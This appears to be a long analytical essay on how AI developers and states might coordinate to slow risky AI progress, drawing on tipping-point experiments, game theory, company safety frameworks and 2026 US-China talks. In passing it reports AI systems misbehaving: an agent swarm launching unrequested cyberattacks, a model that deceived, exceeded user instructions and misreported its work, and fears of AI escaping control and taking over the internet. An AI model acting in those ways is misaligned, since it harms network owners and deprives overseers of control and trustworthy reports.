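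Students who could choose the penalty made their own situation worse. According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary by the same three researchers, students who still preferred blue began by setting high penalties. Students who preferred green then raised theirs too, to avoid the costly period when the group would be divided. Five of the six groups stayed with blue even after nearly everyone would have been better off with green.

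Learning what the others wanted helped the students. The poll changed no payoffs, but it showed everybody at once that a majority preferred green. Instant news of what others were doing had the opposite effect. It mostly showed that they were still choosing blue, so students made fewer attempts to start a change. The poll's effect is a reason for AI companies that want a slower pace to say so publicly, as several of their leaders have. But while a student gained nothing by misleading the others in the poll, a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by persuading its rivals to slow down and then pressing ahead.

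Even when a change succeeded, most of the students who went first earned less than they would have if everyone had chosen blue throughout. Groups of ten switched more often than groups of twenty with the same threshold, but they took so long to switch that their average earnings were the lowest of any condition.

Efferson (2021), in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, a commentary on the experiment, explains why some changes are much easier than others. Drivers in Sweden switched from the left side of the road to the right between 4:50 and 5:00 a.m. on 3 September 1967. This was easy because drivers want only to be on the same side as everyone else, and they all want this equally and continue to want it. Agreeing on a name for a face is similar. Where two camps define themselves against each other, Efferson warns, there may be no tipping point, and winning over one camp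 can harden the other. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) finds, in a threshold model, that the same intervention can tip a group, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and how burdensome it is to change. A developer that attracts customers by being less restrictive than its rivals might respond to their restraint by loosening its own rules further.

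### When the lowest choice counts

In both experiments a group could do well even if a few members refused to change. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a game in which one member could spoil the result for all. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes their procedure. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to each other, and each student earned, in dollars,

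0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any level is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, and all the students would have preferred the highest.

The students' first choices of effort level were widely spread, but within ten rounds 72% were choosing 1, the lowest. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% chose 7, the highest. When the cost returned, 84% were at the lowest level within five rounds, even though the students had just seen that almost everybody would choose 7 when it was free. The effect of a temporary subsidy for caution might likewise fail to last if caution still costs something once the subsidy ends.

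Pairs often avoided this collapse. Crawford notes that most people seem to regard the highest effort as a good bet in small groups but not in large ones. If a student considers only levels 7 and 1, level 7 is the better bet when the chance that all the others choose it is above 50%. With 15 others who decide independently, the student must be more than 95% confident that each of them will choose it.

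The share of people needed to move a group up from the lowest choice also depends on the group's size. In a pair, one person who moves to 7 gives the other a reason to follow. In a group of 16, the last person gains by moving to 7 only if the other fifteen all do, so the critical coalition is 94% of the group. Coordination is still easier in this game than in a contest for customers, because a student who chose 1 while the others chose 7 earned less than they would have by also choosing 7.

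### From one agent to a majority

The critical share can vary enormously even when the rules and payoffs stay the same. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of AI agents play a version of the naming game. All agents in a group ran on the same language model, and the researchers tried four models released in 2023 and 2024. In the tests of committed minorities, the agents chose between two letters and could see only their last few rounds. Once a group had settled on one letter, some agents began to insist on the other.

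A committed minority of 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, could be enough to tip the rest when the agents ran on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With Llama-2-70b-Chat, it could take 67%. Groups running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct switched from one of the letters to the other without any committed agents.

Agents that had not yet played showed no significant preference between the letters Q and M. A preference appeared as they reacted to failed matches. A Llama-3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such differences made one letter more likely to win and harder to dislodge afterwards. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the critical share depends on which conventions compete.

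Restraint and adoption differ from each other far more than two letters do, so there is little reason to expect the same share of a group to tip the rest in both directions. In the ten-firm example, too, it takes more firms to tip the rest back to restraint than to tip them into adoption, especially if going back is costly.

### Why no percentage carries over to frontier AI

Only a few companies develop the most advanced systems. Among five companies, no group makes up exactly a quarter, since one company is 20% and two are 40%. Which companies hold back also matters. Suppose the five hold 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the market, and each will hold back once companies with at least half of the market do. The two largest can then tip the other three. The three smallest are a majority of the companies, but they cannot tip the two largest because together they hold only 30% of the market.

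When one firm in the ten-firm example stops, adoption also becomes more profitable for the others. In the naming game, by contrast, every convert to the new name made the old one less profitable, because fewer partners used it. The confederates could keep using the new name at a loss because they were working for the researchers. A company that held back at a loss would have to explain the loss to its investors while its rivals earned more.

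The students risked small sums and could try again in the next round. A company that holds back alone may permanently lose staff and customers, which makes going first less attractive than it was in the laboratory. But a disaster could leave nobody able to try again, and a company that believed this might hold back with fewer partners than the students needed. High stakes could therefore raise or lower the critical share.

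Finally, a group can tip toward restraint without becoming safe. Centola and colleagues counted a new name as successful once more than half of the uncommitted members used it, and those who kept the old name cost their partners 10 cents per mismatch. If the danger comes from the least careful developer, nine developers out of ten could hold back and leave the danger almost unchanged. It would fall much only if the tenth also held back, and that depends on the tenth's own estimate of the risk and on what it could earn by carrying on alone.

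## How AI companies have tied restraint to their rivals' conduct

Since 2023, leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, in which a company lists the capabilities it considers most dangerous and the safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases models with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each used these documents to explain how their own caution may depend on their rivals'.

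### What the frameworks promise

In April 2025 OpenAI added a rule to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lets it lower its safeguards for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability of that kind without comparable safeguards. The framework covers capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. "High" capability makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" capability opens new ones. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened and publicly announce any change to its safeguards, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information that supports this claim. OpenAI reasons that such a release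 would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards could prevent less of the harm.

Anthropic changed its policy more sharply. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that pledge in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace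 and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay for as long as it takes to match or exceed their safeguards.

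Neither situation covers a rival releasing a comparable system without comparable safeguards, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It says it would still "strongly consider pausing".

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a comparable system with weaker safeguards | Makes no promise to delay | May lower its safeguards, within limits |
| All close rivals show strong safeguards | Matches or exceeds them, with a delay if necessary | Keeps its own standard |
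| The company has a clear lead | Delays until it can argue that its model is safe or the lead is gone | Keeps its own standard |
| The company cannot tell how careful its rivals are | Makes no promise to delay | Keeps its own standard |

Google DeepMind (2025) stated a broader condition in version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition is so general that rivals cannot tell how many of them would have to comply, or how fully. In April 2026, Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), with stronger security against misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an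 independent summary, finds that the company still relies on its internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### A promise that depends on rivals

A conditional promise can support restraint in the same way as the threat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a rival demonstrates strong safeguards, Anthropic is committed to matching them, even if that means a delay, but the rival loses this assurance if it cuts corners. Anthropic's old pledge did not reward restraint in this way, because a rival could have raced ahead and still expected Anthropic to pause.

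The same promise also lapses if even one competitor with a highly capable model lacks strong safeguards or cannot show that it has them. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did. If every developer made this promise, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but they would still have to reach the better equilibrium. They might all keep to strong safeguards, or they might all wait for evidence that never came.

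When in doubt about a rival's safeguards, OpenAI does the opposite and keeps its own standard until it has confirmed that the rival is less careful. Once a rival's release is confirmed, OpenAI may lower its standard, and its lower limit then moves with the rival's. Suppose safeguards run on a scale from 0 to 100, most developers are at 80, and one releases a system at 40. Developers with a rule like OpenAI's could go down to just above 40. If the careless developer then dropped to 30 to regain its advantage, the others could follow it down again. The main protection is therefore the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI's own leadership decides whether a change meets it.

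How easily a company could meet that condition depends on the kind of danger. In Polborn's contest, a stricter developer can loosen its restrictions to the loosest rival's level without adding to the risk. Misuse can work this way, since a second unguarded model may add little risk if criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one of similar ability. But each model that might act against its developer's wishes is a separate danger, so weakening its safeguards adds to the total risk, as each adopter does in the original ten-firm example.

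Rivals also learned from Anthropic's decision to rewrite its policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

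Under the old policy, Anthropic had already said, in a footnote to the October 2024 version, that it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Even so, the new policy meant that anyone who had counted on Anthropic to pause alone had to reconsider. This could give a rival that was only just confident enough to hold back a reason to adopt, but a rival that had hoped to profit from Anthropic's pause now had reason to expect less from racing.

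### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the tools to pace all the leading developers at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

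The statement resembles the poll that helped most groups switch in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. But the signatories asked only for the means to slow down, and they did not commit their employers to anything. Rivals therefore learned that many senior people at competing companies wanted the option to slow down, but not how many companies would have to do so before any particular company joined them.

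On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

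He proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first of these proposals, evaluator access, on its own. The standards and limits required the participation of other companies and, for some forms of coordination, government support, and the international agreements required the participation of other states.

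Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slower pace, and the company promised to let outsiders watch it, but it did not promise to slow down by itself. This is in line with Fudenberg and Koh's suggestion of an evaluator inside the company. It also fits Anthropic's policy since February, under which the company accepts some burdens alone but makes longer delays depend on what its competitors do.

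*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of them named a speed or a date. Altman went further, saying that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In this small case of reciprocity, a rival matched one company's specific promise within days.

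In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. His description fits an assurance game better, because in a prisoner's dilemma no such assurance would persuade either company to slow down.

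### Acts that cost something

OpenAI had slowed some of its own work before Amodei's essay. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing, and that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

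None of this depended on a rival doing the same, so OpenAI was willing to hold back alone at least briefly. But it had its own reasons for caution, since it had just lost control of its agents and its framework required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The pause also lasted only two weeks, far short of the twelve-month pause by all the major developers that Dasdan would accept as a refutation of the prisoner's dilemma.

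On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). That month OpenAI also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

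Rivals can learn more from an act like this than from an endorsement. Suppose a rival thinks a company has a 60% chance of holding back if others do, which is below the 71% that restraint required in the two-developer table. Suppose also that 90% of companies that would hold back call publicly for a slower pace, as do 80% of those that would not, because they would gain if their rivals slowed down. Hearing such a call should raise the rival's estimate only to 63%. If half of the willing companies would shelve a model shortly before its launch, but only a fifth of the unwilling ones would, seeing a company do so should raise the estimate from 60% to 79%, enough to make restraint the better choice.

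These shares are invented, and the real ones depend on why a company would shelve a model. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so even a company that ignored every risk to outsiders might have held GPT-6.1 Astra back. Rivals would learn more if OpenAI gave up a model that was profitable and safe for its customers but dangerous to everyone else. A successor came out within about two months, so rivals had evidence that OpenAI would delay a flawed model, but not that it would slow its whole programme.

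### The antitrust obstacle

A joint slowdown may also be illegal. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit competition, though it generally allows companies to act alike if each decides for itself. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. On 18 September, six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

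The lawsuit makes it riskier for companies to reassure each other in public. In an assurance game, a company can make restraint easier by announcing that it will slow down if others do. But plaintiffs can present such an announcement as an offer and the rivals' endorsements as acceptance. The companies can answer that each leader spoke independently and that nobody agreed to a particular limit. Vaguer statements strengthen this defence but reassure rivals less.

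ABC News reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of measures a company would take whatever its rivals did, such as pausing its own training or admitting evaluators, but not of limits that each company would accept only if the others did too. Altman therefore answered Amodei's request only for the first kind of measure.

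Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their preference is reasonable, because an exemption could protect an agreement that raised profits without removing the danger, such as the one in which Fudenberg and Koh's two firms take turns to race. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies what they may discuss and still leave such a deal open to challenge. But guidance does not prevent private customers, such as the September plaintiffs, from suing. A limit set by law, like those Amodei proposed in November, would make an agreement between the companies unnecessary.

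### Whom the calls serve

Some critics doubt that the companies want to slow down at all. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to the advantage of the companies it is supposed to control. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, since the midterm elections were seven weeks away and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. The companies could have had this motive and still been sincere.

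Safety rules can protect established companies, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford evaluators, monitoring and safety reports more easily than a newcomer can. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, but legislators might not follow that recommendation.

Whether a speed limit protects the leader depends on what it restricts. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a newcomer's is 80. If nobody may advance by more than 10 a year, the newcomer stays 20 behind for as long as the limit lasts. If the limit restricts only how fast the highest level reached so far can rise, a newcomer that advances by 20 a year catches up in two years. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule works this second way, so the leader gives up its lead. The objection that speed limits protect incumbents is therefore much stronger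 against a uniform limit than against one that holds back only the front-runners.

Another complaint is that the companies give up little by making these calls. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a sincere company would also find coordination attractive for this reason, since it could hold back without falling behind its rivals. The endorsements also had some financial cost. Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. The postponement is weak evidence of restraint, however, because a company can delay a share sale and still develop AI at full speed.

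Sacks's dare would not show which companies are sincere, because a company in an assurance game can want a general slowdown and still refuse to go first, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma would. Steps that are easy for a company that means to keep an agreement but hard for one that means to break it are more revealing. Admitting the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could be such a step if they can see unreleased models and are free to report what they find. A company that planned to race in secret would have good reason to keep them out.

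## How the problem changes between states

A government can fine a company that breaks a safety rule, but nobody can do the same to the United States or China. Either can leave an agreement, and the other can then respond only with its own measures, such as sanctions, export controls or force.

A state also has more to lose by holding back alone. Investors in a firm that falls behind lose money but can put what is left into something else, whereas a state that falls far behind a hostile rival may lose territory or independence that it cannot recover with money. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0 in the two-developer table, the confidence each side needs that the other will also hold back rises from 71% to 88%.

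That confidence is harder to justify because states keep military projects secret. But the small number of players helps. If only two states can build the most dangerous systems, each has one rival to watch instead of nine, and each knows that its own choice matters.

### When one state's safety threatens another

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. The security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

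| | Others can tell defence from offence | Others cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Preparations cause alarm, but all can still be fairly safe |
| **Attack is easier** | Peaceful states can show what they are, and aggressors give themselves away | The most dangerous case |

One of Jervis's measures is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose neither state can tell what the other's forces are for. If 50 cents is enough, an extra $100 million from one state leads its rival to add $50 million, the first state then adds $25 million, and the total increase approaches $200 million. If it takes $1.20, each response is larger than the one before, and spending keeps rising.

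Advanced AI may belong in the most dangerous case. A model that finds software flaws helps its owner repair them and also break into other people's systems, and outsiders cannot tell from the size of a training run which use the owner intends. If the first state with superintelligence could disarm all the others, attack would have the advantage too. However, a state can take some precautions without making its rival less safe, such as testing its models for dangerous behaviour or requiring a person to approve each missile launch.

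### Leaders, laggards and hostility

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models when a state deploys a risky technology before learning to make it safe. Two states compete for a strategic advantage. The leader starts at knowledge level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and each has a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology without risk.

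Before then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which is less likely to cause a disaster but also less likely to win. If there is a disaster, both states get −1, whoever caused it. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

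In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, each state has a 25% chance of moving up each period, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The states' behavior depends on the risk of the most powerful version. The last column follows from the model's formulas.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
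|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Deploys it | Deploys it | Deploy it | 17% |
| 18% | Deploys the weaker version | Waits | Deploy it | 9% |
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Deploy the weaker version | 4% |

The laggard waits once the risk exceeds about 17%, and the leader once it exceeds about 20%. Safety research can therefore make disaster more likely. If it cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 16%, both states start to use that version, and the chance of disaster rises from 4% to 17%. Further cuts in risk do help, because both states already use that version and cannot become any bolder. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings with a rival power until the findings reduce the risk substantially.

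The table shows only the safest equilibrium in each case. At a risk of 25%, two level states can each expect −0.22 if both deploy the weaker version and −0.37 if both deploy the powerful one. A state that switches alone does worse, getting −0.26 in the first case and −0.47 in the second. This is another assurance game, in which a state should deploy the weaker version only if it is at least about 71% confident that its rival will too, which happens to be the same threshold as in the two-developer table.

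More enmity never makes the race safer in this model. With enmity at 0.3, two evenly matched states can both keep to the weaker version once the powerful one carries a risk of about a fifth. With enmity at 0.6, that risk must reach about a third.

The gap between the states can work in either direction. Suppose that the weaker version is quite safe, that the powerful one is moderately risky, and that states learn either slowly or fast. What happens then depends on the enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's technology works:

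- If the product is no more than twice the weaker version's risk, neither state deploys anything before mastering it.
- If the product is higher, but below a second limit, the laggard waits until it catches up, and then both states deploy the weaker version. A close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.
- If the product is above the second limit, the laggard gambles while it is still behind. Catching up would let it achieve the same performance at less risk, so a close race is safer.

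For example, if the weaker version's risk is 1% and the laggard's technology has a 10% chance of working, neither state deploys early unless enmity exceeds 0.2. Askell and colleagues disagreed with Fudenberg and Koh about close races, but either view can be right here, depending on how much the rivals fear each other's victory. A leader facing a reckless laggard may also deploy sooner, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

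### Races played out around a table

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each turn, every team divides its research effort and chooses up to two other actions, some of them secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

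In only a few games did teams agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one important team was not. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from finishing. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

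The games that went well usually involved coordination between states, and sometimes a pause before the last stage of development. The facilitators came to believe that each side often needed a guarantee that it would keep its own system of government, because a state has little reason to let a rival finish developing AI that it expects to end its independence. They also saw trust collapse when an American election brought in a president who abandoned earlier commitments.

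These observations are better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often one would. The three facilitators designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and no session took place in China, so the cautious China that often appeared in the games shows how Western players imagine its government. Players also have more reason to defect when a game is about to end, because no turns remain in which to punish them, though a real race that ended in one side's permanent dominance would have the same problem.

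### Does American restraint hand China the lead?

The usual objection to a slowdown in the United States is that China would take the lead. The strength of this objection depends first on how far ahead the United States is. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

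If American developers stopped making progress while Chinese developers kept up their pace, China would catch up in about three months by the first estimate and six or seven by the second. A two-week pause like OpenAI's in the summer would leave most of the lead intact, but a year's pause would not. Both estimates compare released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so their real lead may be longer.

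China would also need more time to catch up if its developers depend on American progress, for instance by training their models on the output of American ones. If half their speed came from this, a three-month lead would take six months to close. A developer that only copies others can catch up with them but not overtake them.

Chip controls may lengthen the lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which is not Nvidia's best (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department also restricted the chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese developer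 of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

If the controls work, they weaken the case against restraint, because a longer lead gives American developers more time to spend on safety before China catches up. Bessent draws the opposite conclusion, telling CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. That threat is a reason to keep a lead, but not to extend it at any risk. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, pushing a hostile rival further behind can make it more reckless, unless it falls so far behind that taking risks is hopeless.

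The objection also assumes that China's behaviour is fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and the chip controls may be an example. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and a country that fears losing its supply has good reason to do so. But this is weak evidence, since Stafford and colleagues describe heavy Chinese state investment in chips as early as 2022, and some of it would probably have happened without any controls.

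Nobody knows whether China would match an American slowdown. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's appeal is only weak evidence that China would accept a limit, because a country that is behind gains from a general slowdown even if it plans to cheat later. The objection is strong against a long American pause that China would ignore, weak against a pause shorter than America's lead, and irrelevant to a pause that China matches.

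### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely on deterrence instead of trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War. They think the great powers are already in this stand-off, and that states should strengthen it by making clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

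No court can penalize a state for adopting a risky capability, but the threat of sabotage could deter it in the same way. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player that adopts alone gets 12, against 10 for mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave it with 4, adopting alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 25%. The states don't need to trust each other for this to work, but the rival must be able and willing to attack.

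The main objection is that the rival has to know when to attack. A state that retaliates against a nuclear strike has already seen the strike, but sabotage has to come before a project succeeds, when its purpose and progress are still uncertain. Suppose that one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that a spy agency raises the alarm over 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on all of them would mostly attack harmless projects, and any of those attacks could start a war.

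The threat of sabotage also makes ordinary security look aggressive. A state that moves its data centres underground or improves their cybersecurity may only want to prevent theft, but it also takes away its rival's means of sabotage. By Jervis's reasoning, this gives the rival cause for alarm and a reason to strike while it still can.

In the Intelligence Rising games, states that were behind did attack, so the threat was believable. But the leading states had carried on, and the attacks made the situation worse. The games took place before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal, so they do not test a version in which states announce their limits beforehand.

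### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same two measures but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

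Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

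| Agreement | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |
| AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview |

Even Bessent's description leaves room for dispute. In the interview AsiaOne reported, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of a "major military operation", without saying what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

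A rule that a person must approve major attacks is a precaution that threatens nobody, which may be why the two leaders could agree on it while competing over everything else. But compliance would be hard to check, because an attack looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it. A state that suspected its rival of automating its forces to react faster might automate its own.

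The incident channel addresses a different danger. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign networks, a quick explanation could keep the other government from mistaking the accident for an act of war. The channel would not reveal a secret training run. Nothing the two governments put in writing in September limits which AI systems either country may build or how fast.

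## Interventions that can move a group to restraint

Ten firms that have all adopted a risky capability get a payoff of 1.5 each, although each would get 10 if they all held back. Anyone who wants to move them to restraint can change their payoffs, their expectations of each other, what they can observe, or who competes. Changing only what they can observe would do little, because they would just see that everyone has adopted. The other three methods can work, but their costs differ greatly.

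### What it costs to move the ten firms

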